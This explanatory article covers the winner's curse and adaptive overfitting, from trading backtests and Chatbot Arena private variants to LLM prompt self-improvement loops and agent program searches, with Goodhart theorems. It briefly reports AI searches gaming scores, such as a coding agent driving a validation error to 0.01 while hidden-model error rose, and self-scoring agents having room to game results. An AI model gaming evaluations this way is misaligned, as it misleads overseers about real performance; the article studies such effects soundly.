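When AI agents write the programs, the apparent number of candidates can be very large. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) assembled 16,977 machine-learning programs, some written by human engineers and some by agents. The agents made most of their programs by modifying earlier ones, so there were probably far fewer distinct ideas than programs. Programs chosen by the score that had guided the agent performed up to 47% worse than the best program found.

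### Attempts that nobody reports

A fraudulent financial adviser can build up a perfect record by sending 10,240 letters, half predicting that a share will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the adviser writes again only to the people who received the correct prediction. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct predictions, and each of them sees only their own letters, so the pool of candidates appears to contain just one. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, use this example to explain a common problem with trading strategies.

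Traders usually test a strategy with a *backtest*, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. They often score it by its Sharpe ratio, roughly the average return divided by the variability of the returns. Bailey and colleagues report that, with five years of daily prices, the best of about 45 independent variants of a worthless strategy can be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1. A worthless strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio, measured over T years, has a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. The largest of 45 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.2 × 0.45 is about 1. With ten years of prices, it would take about 750 variants to reach the same ratio.

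Anyone with a computer can test 750 variants. Bailey and colleagues built an online tool that generates random prices and searches for the best version of a very simple monthly strategy. It varies the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gives 55,000 combinations on typical settings. Over 400 runs, the winning versions averaged a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 on the prices used to choose them and about zero on new prices.

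Many of these 55,000 combinations are similar. For example, entering the market on the fifth of the month instead of the sixth results in nearly the same trades. Over ten years of random prices, 55,000 independent strategies would produce a top Sharpe ratio of about 1.35, and fewer than 300 would be enough to produce 0.9. Correcting for 55,000 independent attempts would therefore correct too much, though someone who saw only the winner would not correct at all.

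Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that analysts and academics rarely report how many versions of a strategy they tried, which leaves investors unable to judge how much of a backtest's result is luck. They also show that the chosen strategy's expected later return is zero if prices move randomly, but can be negative if past price movements affect later ones. A strategy that did well because prices had moved unusually far in one direction may lose money when they come back.

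### The Quantopian algorithms

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. It kept the algorithms and a record of the backtests, so its staff could count how many backtests had been run, a number researchers usually have to guess. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance over at least six months of market data from after they were developed.

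The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance (R² < 0.025). Risk measures such as volatility predicted later performance better. So did a machine-learning model that combined many backtest features, which reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms it had not been trained on. A portfolio based on the model's predictions did significantly better than one made up of the algorithms with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

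The relationship is weak partly because the later period is short. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from chance alone. Even if true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation as large as 1 across algorithms, knowing them exactly would explain only a third of the variance in six-month results. But the short period can't be the whole explanation, because the machine-learning model predicted differences between algorithms that the backtest Sharpe ratio did not.

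Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more an author had backtested a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later performance. Hidden attempts should produce this pattern, and researchers rarely have a count of them. The finding doesn't prove that the extra backtests caused the gap, because authors with weak ideas may have kept trying for longer. Successive backtests also aren't independent attempts, since authors usually change a strategy in response to the last result.

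Even a full count of backtests can miss part of the candidate pool. In the forum discussion of the paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest said they had picked the winning algorithm's stocks by searching online for lists of the best performers during the backtest period. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest, but its performance then collapsed. The people who compiled those lists had already compared a great many stocks, but none of those comparisons appeared in the winner's record.

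### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested several private variants of a model there and published only the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,900 matches from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard before Llama 4's release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

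Singh and colleagues simulated how much this raised the published score. They reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they added that the simulation confused real differences between variants with chance errors in their scores, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

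The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that choosing the top scorer among 50 identical variants gains 17.7 points, which must be all luck. Their approximate formula overestimates the gain. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, not far from the operators' 11. When they let the variants' true scores differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain rises to about 56 points by their approximation and 47 by the exact calculation. Of those 47 points, 43 reflect a real difference in how much voters like the variant, and only about 4 are inflation. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and warn that more votes won't remove it, but the 43 points would remain because the chosen variant really is that much more popular than the average one.

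Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer who is allowed to publish whichever copy scored higher will gain from that kind of noise.

The operators therefore have the better case on inflation. The complaint about fairness still holds, because a developer who can choose among 27 variants will tend to beat an equally capable one who submits a single model. The operators say that private testing was open to everyone under a policy public since March 2024, but Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product.

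Whether the 43 points are real depends on what we mean by true quality. They are real if we mean popularity with Arena's voters, but if we mean general usefulness, some of them may be error that more votes from the same public won't correct. Meta's Llama 4 entry illustrates the difference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they added the openly released version to the leaderboard separately.

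The rules have since changed, but not in the way Singh and colleagues most wanted. They had asked the operators to publish every private result permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The policy LMArena (2025) issued that September explicitly allows developers to test multiple variants. It marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in after its release. If the final score combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, the inflation from choosing on the old votes falls by half. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, added a rule that if a model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules, and Arena still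 sends private results only to the developer. LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

### A hundred laboratories with one model each

Suppose that a hundred laboratories each build one model, test it once on the same 400 questions, and publish the score whatever it is. Assume for simplicity that the models are equally good and that their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.29 points. Even though every score is published, the top one is still 5.7 points too high on average.

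The overstatement arises when someone uses the ranking to decide which score to quote. A newspaper that reports the highest score as the state of the art overstates it by 5.7 points on average, and a customer who buys the top model because of its score should expect it to fall short of that score by the same amount. A customer who had already decided to buy from the 37th laboratory can take that laboratory's score at face value, since its average error is zero.

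The winning laboratory tested only one model and would have published a bad score too, so over many such contests its published scores would be right on average. But if it advertises its score only when it wins, the advertised scores will be inflated, even though it never tested a second model.

Suppose that one laboratory privately tests a hundred equally good variants and publishes the best, while another publishes its only model. The first laboratory's score is inflated by 5.7 points before the laboratories are ranked, and it stays inflated even if a third laboratory wins. The score would also mislead a customer who had already chosen the first laboratory.

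The two kinds of selection can also add up. If each of the hundred laboratories publishes the best of ten private variants, the published scores are too high by 3.5 points on average, and the top one by 7.4, because it is really the best of 1,000 candidates. A reader who tries to correct the top score by shrinking it towards the published average will shrink it towards a number that is itself 3.5 points too high.

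## Searches that reuse the test set

Developers on Quantopian usually changed a strategy after seeing its latest backtest, then tested it again on the same prices. This is an *adaptive search*, in which the developer uses earlier scores to choose which candidates to try next. In a *fixed pool*, every candidate exists before anyone sees a score, as with the hundred laboratories that each built one model.

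An adaptive search is subject to the winner's curse, like any other method that picks the top score. It also builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well partly by luck, so the luck can accumulate. Researchers call the resulting inflation in scores *adaptive overfitting*.

### The guarantee for a fixed pool

Suppose a chooser settles on n candidates and only then draws m fresh questions, which each candidate gets right or wrong. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score misses true quality by more than t:

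P(|U − V| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

The chance that at least one of the n scores misses by more than t is at most n times this limit. Setting the result to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(40n) / 2m).

There is then at least a 95% chance that no score in the pool, including the winner's, is wrong by more than t. The ceiling t grows with the square root of the logarithm of n and shrinks with the square root of m. For 100 candidates and 400 questions, it is 10.2 points. Increasing the pool to 10,000 candidates raises it only to 12.7 points, while keeping 100 candidates and using 1,600 questions halves it to 5.1. The ceiling holds however much the candidates differ in quality and however closely their errors are related. Because it covers so many cases, it is usually well above the typical error. In the earlier example with 100 varied candidates and 400 questions, the winner's score was inflated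 by an average of 4.3 points.

### What changes when scores guide the search

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the candidate does not depend on which questions are in the test. In an adaptive search, the second candidate depends on the first one's score, which depends on the questions.

An artificial example shows how much reusing a test set can inflate scores. Imagine a test of 400 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers come from coin tosses, so every possible program has a true quality of 50% and would score about that on new questions. A developer tests 100 programs that guess at random, and the best scores about 56%. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and builds one more program that answers each question by a majority vote of the hundred. This program scores about 65%. With 1,000 guessers, the best one scores about 58% and the majority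 vote about 90%.

Counting every candidate that the search might have produced restores the guarantee. If the developer fixes the search procedure in advance, the hundredth candidate depends only on the 99 scores before it. A score on 400 questions can take 401 values, so there are at most 401⁹⁹ possible hundredth candidates. The ceiling for that candidate is then 86 points, which is too high to be useful. If the procedure uses only a yes or no after each test, such as whether the new candidate beat the old one, there are at most 2⁹⁹ possibilities and the ceiling is 30 points. The danger therefore depends on how much information the search receives from the test, as well as on the number of candidates.

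A developer can also search on one set of data and make the final choice on another. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) had coding agents write kernels, which are functions that tell a statistical model how similar two inputs are. Scores on training tasks guided later proposals. The researchers then froze all the accepted programs and chose among them using validation tasks that the search had never used. Because this final choice was from a fixed pool, the guarantee depends on the number of frozen programs rather than on the vast number an agent could have written. The pool was tiny because each search had twelve runs, each of which submitted at most one program.

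In seven searches with a mix of three language models, six of the chosen kernels beat the strongest standard kernel on kinds of function used in neither the search nor the validation. The guarantee applies only to new tasks of the same kind as the validation tasks, so it doesn't cover this result.

### A language model that rewrites its instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measures adaptive searches in detail. Its loop starts from a one-sentence instruction for a language model. In each generation, a model reads the current instruction (the *incumbent*), a description of the task and four examples of mistakes, then produces four rewrites. The loop scores the rewrites on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the incumbent. It uses the same selection set in every generation and typically runs for 20 generations. The tasks were sorting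 questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The researchers also had 600 held-out questions per task that the loop never used to make decisions. In some runs they scored every rewrite on these questions and found that most rewrites lowered accuracy. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the incumbent. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger models' rewrites were little better.

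For the main study, the researchers fixed their hypotheses before the first run and drew the examples of mistakes from a separate set of questions, so the selection questions influenced the search only through the choice of rewrites. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77.

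These gaps are large, but adaptivity may not be the main cause. Choosing once from 80 unrelated candidates, each with a true accuracy of about 50%, would inflate the winner's score by about 30 percentage points on a 16-question test. The loop produced about 80 rewrites but less inflation, presumably because the rewrites shared many errors and most were too poor to win. The gap also shrank roughly as it would for a fixed pool, where using sixteen times as many questions should cut the inflation to a quarter.

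The held-out gains varied by task. On TREC, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and by 24.2 points with 256. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, well within the noise. An earlier exploratory experiment had suggested that the loop made the Banking77 instructions substantially worse, but that result did not replicate. In the main study, the loop mostly raised the selection score on this task without improving held-out accuracy.

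Real progress was harder when the search started from a good instruction. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with an instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

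### Two prompt optimizers compared

The same study tested two published tools that improve prompts automatically. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start and then searches among them. Scores influence the order in which it tries them, but the pool is nearly fixed. GEPA keeps writing new instructions based on earlier ones, and validation scores help determine which programs it retains. Both return the candidate with the best validation score. The table shows the average gain over the starting program, in percentage points. GEPA's results are for a budget of 2,250 evaluations.

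| Tool | Task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA | TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

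The researchers compared the overstatement (the reported gain minus the held-out gain) with the value a formula predicts for a single choice from a pool of the same size. With 16 questions, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points for MIPROv2 on TREC and 7.7 on Banking77, and the observed values were 5.5 and 6.6. For GEPA, it predicted 14.1 and 12.6, and the observed values were 26.5 and 18.8. The formula, which assumes a fixed pool, was thus slightly too high for MIPROv2, whose pool is nearly fixed, and clearly too low for GEPA, which is adaptive. The researchers attribute the low predictions to GEPA's pool already consisting of programs that did well on the validation set. Each condition had only five runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but in all the conditions where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

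More accurate scores did not always lead to better instructions. GEPA's held-out gain was about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256. Testing each program on fewer questions let it build 91 programs instead of 9 within the same budget, and the extra search seems to have made up for the less accurate choices. MIPROv2, however, chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, and the larger set nearly doubled its held-out gain on TREC. A GEPA user who wants a good instruction may therefore do well with a small validation set, provided they don't treat the validation score as an accurate measure of performance.

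### When the incumbent was lucky

The first rewrite that a loop adopts usually owes part of its high score to luck. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites adopted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the researchers' model predicted. The inflation in the incumbent's score then grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the second half of the run.

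Later adoptions added 5.2 points of inflation on average, less than the first adoption and less than the 9.7 points the same model would have predicted on fresh questions. The likely reason is *lock-in*, the study's term for a lucky incumbent keeping its high score because the questions don't change. A later rewrite must beat that score to replace it. If the incumbent's score is 12 points too high, a rewrite without similar luck must be more than 12 points better to win. Lock-in could block real improvements, but it could also keep out harmful rewrites.

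Drawing new questions in every generation would prevent lock-in. An experiment on TREC tested this with 64 questions and three runs. With new questions, the loop adopted 33 rewrites instead of 16, a larger share of them did harm, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment was small, and the runs with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites per generation. But the result makes sense when most rewrites are harmful. If every rewrite lowers quality by the same amount, some will still win by luck on each generation's new questions, and the incumbent will get steadily worse while every adoption looks like progress. Reusing the test set gives a misleading score but may prevent this decline.

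### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a rewrite. The researchers compared the "greedy" rule, which accepts any apparent improvement, with several alternatives. One rule uses McNemar's test and accepts a rewrite only if the improvement is statistically significant. "Select-then-confirm" chooses a rewrite on half of the questions and requires it to beat the current version on the other half. A Bayesian rule shrinks each measured gain, using a pilot run to estimate how good a typical rewrite is.

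The stricter rules worked for single decisions. With 16 fresh questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule.

The advantage disappeared over complete runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. Using McNemar's test lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two rewrites in total, while the greedy rule accepted 22. Sixteen questions are rarely enough to prove that a rewrite is better, so the loop ends close to where it began if proof is required. The greedy rule accepted some bad rewrites, but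 also the early ones that brought most of the gain. Lock-in may have helped too, because an incumbent that scored high by luck is harder to replace even without a formal rule.

### Thirty-four methods and six models

The most extreme overfitting came from a search with only 34 candidates. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten expensive tests of agents that operate computers. They gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to invent methods that pick 32 tasks and use a model's results on them to predict its score on all 107. They scored each method by fitting it to five models and measuring its prediction error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw the average error and could revise its method. They kept a seventh model's results hidden from the agent throughout.

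Over the 34 methods, the validation error on the visible models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model is a weak test, so the search may have helped a little with models in general. Still, the gap between the final errors leaves little doubt that the validation score had become meaningless.

The agent could change both the choice of tasks and the prediction formula, and it received a precise error after each attempt. With only six models to predict, it could keep adjusting until nearly all the visible error was gone. The number of candidates can't explain such a low error, because thirty-four methods designed in advance would be unlikely to include one that predicted six models almost perfectly by luck.

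### Overfitting or noisy evaluation?

True quality can fall during a long search for reasons other than adaptive overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that write machine-learning programs for past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Earlier studies had found that such agents did worse if they searched for too long, and had attributed this to overfitting.

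In those earlier systems, each agent split the data into training and validation sets itself and reported its own score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline with this setup. They then gave all candidates the same fixed split, hid the validation answers from the agents, and had separate software calculate the scores. They used one hidden part of the data to guide the search and reserved another for the final choice.

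The decline disappeared under the new arrangement. The agents' average percentile rank among the competition's entrants rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72, whereas under the old arrangement it had slipped from 56.8 to 56.3. The researchers also tried making the final choice with the same data that had guided the search. This should have led to clearly worse choices if the search had overfitted that data, but it made very little difference. They concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, and added that true overfitting might still appear with more computing power.

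That conclusion seems right, but the "noise" includes a winner's curse. When each candidate is scored on its own split of the data, picking the top score favors candidates with lucky splits. Using a common split removes much of this effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this, because taking the scoring away from the agents also removed programming errors and opportunities to game the score. In one case, a bug had produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data.

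### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets for years, so adaptive overfitting should be easy to find there. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) review the evidence in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking changed little, and accuracy on the new images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. If the leading models had ranked highly because of overfitting, they should have lost their lead on the new images. The drop therefore seems to come largely from differences between the old and new images.

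Kaggle competitions provide another check because entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout, while the final ranking uses separate private data. Roelofs and colleagues examined these competitions in 2019 and found results broadly consistent with those from ImageNet.

Fregonara and colleagues then ran their own experiment on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast a model learns. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 settings at random, trained a model with each, and compared the setting that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. The difference between the two models' test scores measures how much a developer gains by tuning on the test set. If the two sets are the same size, this difference also equals the average inflation, because neither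 way of choosing finds better settings than the other.

The gain from tuning on the test set was modest. It was exactly zero in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on the other image task, almost always because the same setting scored highest on both the validation and test sets. Across the two image tasks and one of the language tasks, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model type and task. Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed their rankings, so the researchers suggest that people should be free to do this openly. They warn that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data would still be unfair.

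This experiment is weaker evidence about adaptive search than it may appear. Fregonara and colleagues describe the gain as adaptive overfitting, but they drew all 30 settings at random before seeing any scores, so they were choosing from a fixed pool. They cite earlier work in which a method that uses past scores to pick the next setting overfitted substantially. Comparing the gain with the variation between runs also makes the inflation look less serious than it is, because the variation averages out over many runs and the inflation does not.

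### Why some searches overfit and others don't

The size of the test explains much of the contrast. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score due to chance is about 11 points on 16 questions, but only 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images. A search on ImageNet would therefore have to accumulate a great deal of luck before the effect was noticeable. The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues tested its search on only six models, an even smaller test than 16 questions.

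Real differences between candidates also reduce the effect of luck, as they do in a fixed pool. When one setting is clearly the best, it wins on both the validation set and the test set, so tuning on the test set gains nothing. On the language task MRPC, where the test sets were smaller, the gain was zero in only 13% of runs. The similarity between real models, which Mania and colleagues measured, reduces the effect of luck further.

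The last factor is how much the search uses the scores. In the main study of self-improvement loops, the 32 greedy runs with 16 questions adopted 69 rewrites, about two each. A loop that adopts at most two rewrites in 20 generations, choosing from four each time, could have ended with any of about 3,100 instructions. Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, it is only about a fifth higher for 3,100 candidates than for a fixed pool of 80. The majority vote of random guessers and the coding agent's prediction methods used the scores far more heavily. Most people who submit to a public leaderboard probably behave more like the loop, using scores to decide which ideas to keep.

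### Auditing a search with unused questions

A developer who can't tell which kind of search they are running can check the reported gain with new questions. The study of self-improvement loops scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 questions the loop had never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses on its rewrites. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

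Shrinking each gain using the loop's own data also removed most of the average bias and needed no new questions. But the shrunken estimates were as much as 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high for particular models and tasks, because this method can't detect luck that all the rewrites share with the incumbent.

Even with the audit, the remaining error was about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. An audit of 64 questions can expose a false gain of 20 points, but confirming a real gain of three points takes a few hundred questions. The audit questions also have to stay out of the search, because they become part of the selection set if the developer sees a disappointing result, changes the loop and runs the same audit again.

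## How the tail of the error decides what a larger pool brings

In the example with 400 questions, a pool of 1,000 candidates produced a better winner than a pool of ten, although the winner's score was less believable. That result relied on normally distributed errors. With other kinds of error, the winner's true quality can level off as the pool grows, or rise for a while and then fall.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

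Suppose the candidates are independent draws from one source. Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of possible candidates that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at that quantile. A candidate at u wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's expected quality is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

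Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, base their analysis of best-of-n on this identity. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1, so the winner comes from the top 1/n of the distribution about 63% of the time, and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. With a pool of 1,000, the outcome depends almost entirely on the candidates in the top few thousandths of the distribution. Only ranks matter here, so stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores makes no difference.

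Adding a candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current leader. With n candidates, the leader typically sits near quantile n/(n + 1), so as the pool grows, the outcome depends on Q at higher quantiles. If Q rises all the way to the top, a larger pool never lowers the winner's expected quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the winner's expected quality also has a single peak as the pool grows, and the chooser should stop at the first pool size where another candidate would lower it. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected quality never changes direction more often than Q does.

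The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a pool. Suppose a flaw in the test affects only the top one in 10,000 candidates. It can change the winner's expected quality by at most 1% of the difference between the best and worst possible quality in a pool of 100, but by up to 63% in a pool of 10,000. Someone who watched quality rise steadily as the pool grew to 100 candidates would have almost no evidence about the flaw. The same is true for a pool of any size if the flaw affects only candidates so rare that the pool is very unlikely to contain one.

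OpenAI describes a way to estimate the result of choosing the top scorer from n candidates, for every n up to the size of a single pool whose true qualities are known. The method averages over all possible subsets of size n, weighting each candidate by how often it would have the top score. A pool of 256 answers therefore gives estimates for every n up to 256, but not for larger n.

### How large errors compete with high quality

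A very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or both. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of the candidates are good, with quality 5, and half are poor, with quality 0. To score 40, a good candidate needs an error of 35 and a poor one needs 40. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given score is good.

| Distribution of the error | Score 20 | Score 40 | Score 100 |
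|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 71% | 87% | 99% |
| Laplace, scale 10 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Power law, density proportional to x⁻⁴ for large x | 76% | 63% | 55% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error cuts the likelihood by a larger factor than the one before, so a poor candidate's chance of reaching a given score, relative to a good candidate's, shrinks as the score rises. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, where each extra unit cuts the likelihood by the same factor, so the five-unit advantage makes the same difference at any score. With a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 95, so a score of 100 gives little evidence about which kind of candidate produced it.

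The table doesn't show how likely a pool is to contain these scores. With normal errors, no realistic pool would contain a score of 100. With this power law, one in a thousand of the errors above 10 is also above 100, so a large pool is likely to contain a score that high.

### The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart

Thomas and Kwa (2023) generalised this competition between quality and error in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and proved the results in a technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They study how the average quality of all candidates scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises. Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool has a similar effect to raising t.

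Their main theorem makes three assumptions. First, error is independent of quality, and quality has a finite average. Second, error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. Roughly, if two independent errors add up to something huge, almost certainly one is huge and the other is ordinary. Power laws and log-normal distributions meet this condition. Third, quality has a much lighter tail than error. The chance that quality exceeds t, divided by the chance that error exceeds t, must shrink faster than 1/t, by a margin that the proof specifies.

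Under these conditions, the average quality of the candidates above the threshold returns to the average of the whole pool:

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The chooser keeps finding higher scores, but extreme selection ends up bringing no gain in quality. The proof shows that the error's tail is so flat far out that a few points of quality barely affect a candidate's chance of passing the threshold. Candidates of exceptional quality could still pass without a large error, but they are too rare to change the result.

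The opposite is true when the error has a light tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t as t grows. Normal and bounded errors both have light tails. With such errors, if quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows without limit, whatever the shape of quality's tail.

If quality has a much heavier tail than error, the theorem applies with the two swapped. The *error* of the top scorers then returns to its average, so the highest scores are nearly accurate. This might describe a search for rare, enormous successes using a crude test that seldom makes very large errors.

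A reader of the post suggested averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails. If the probability of an error above x falls as x⁻³, averaging ten evaluations makes very large errors about 100 times rarer, but their probability still falls as x⁻³. Averaging therefore lets the chooser use a larger pool before quality starts to fall, though a large enough pool still removes the benefit of selection.

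### Why independent errors can't make selection worse than random

Among candidates whose error is exactly 10, a score above 90 means a quality above 80, so those scoring above 90 are at least as good on average as the rest of the group. Because error is independent of quality, this group has the same mix of qualities as the whole pool. The same argument applies to every other size of error, so candidates above a threshold are never worse on average than a random pick. It also covers the top of n scores, because the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ rises with u, so it is equivalent to an average over many thresholds.

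A larger pool can thus lose the gain that a smaller one would have brought, but it can't do worse than that. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa compare their term to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model that learns a new task becomes useless at an old one but not much worse than random.

They don't expect independence to hold in practice. They are interested in choosing among research plans, where more ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to judge. Sometimes the dependence helps, as when good work comes with a formal proof that is easy to check.

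Luck alone does no harm in an ordinary test of algorithms, such as one where each candidate answers the same number of randomly drawn right-or-wrong questions. Errors are bounded and depend somewhat on quality, since a candidate that is right 95% of the time has less room for luck than one that is right half the time. But the more questions a candidate gets right, the more likely it is to be one of the better ones, so expected quality rises with the score whatever the mix of quality in the pool. If growing such a pool makes the winner worse, the cause must be something other than which questions happened to come up, such as a flaw in the test. Heavy-tailed luck is a more realistic worry for scores without a ceiling, such as trading profits that depend on one extraordinary day.

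### Three kinds of error in simulation

Gui and colleagues study the case where quality has an upper and a lower limit and error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible as the number of candidates, n, grows. In a typical case the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of n, so going from 100 to 10,000 candidates would remove only about 30% of it. With Laplace errors, the winner's expected quality levels off between the pool's average and the best possible. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, so if any pool size does better than a random pick, there must be a best pool size.

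That best size can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate it for a pool in which half the candidates are good and half are bad, with errors drawn from Student's t distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped, and its tails are heavier when it has fewer "degrees of freedom". The best pool size is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and about 23 for five. The overall amount of noise hardly changes these sizes and mainly affects how much the chooser gains at the best size.

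They also simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of quality, six correlations between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error: normal, Laplace, six versions of Student's t, and one whose size is proportional to quality. For each combination they drew 20,000 pools of 512 candidates and checked whether the winner's average quality had fallen by the time the pool reached full size.

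| Distribution of quality | Clear fall by 512 | Level or unclear | Highest at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Two values | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

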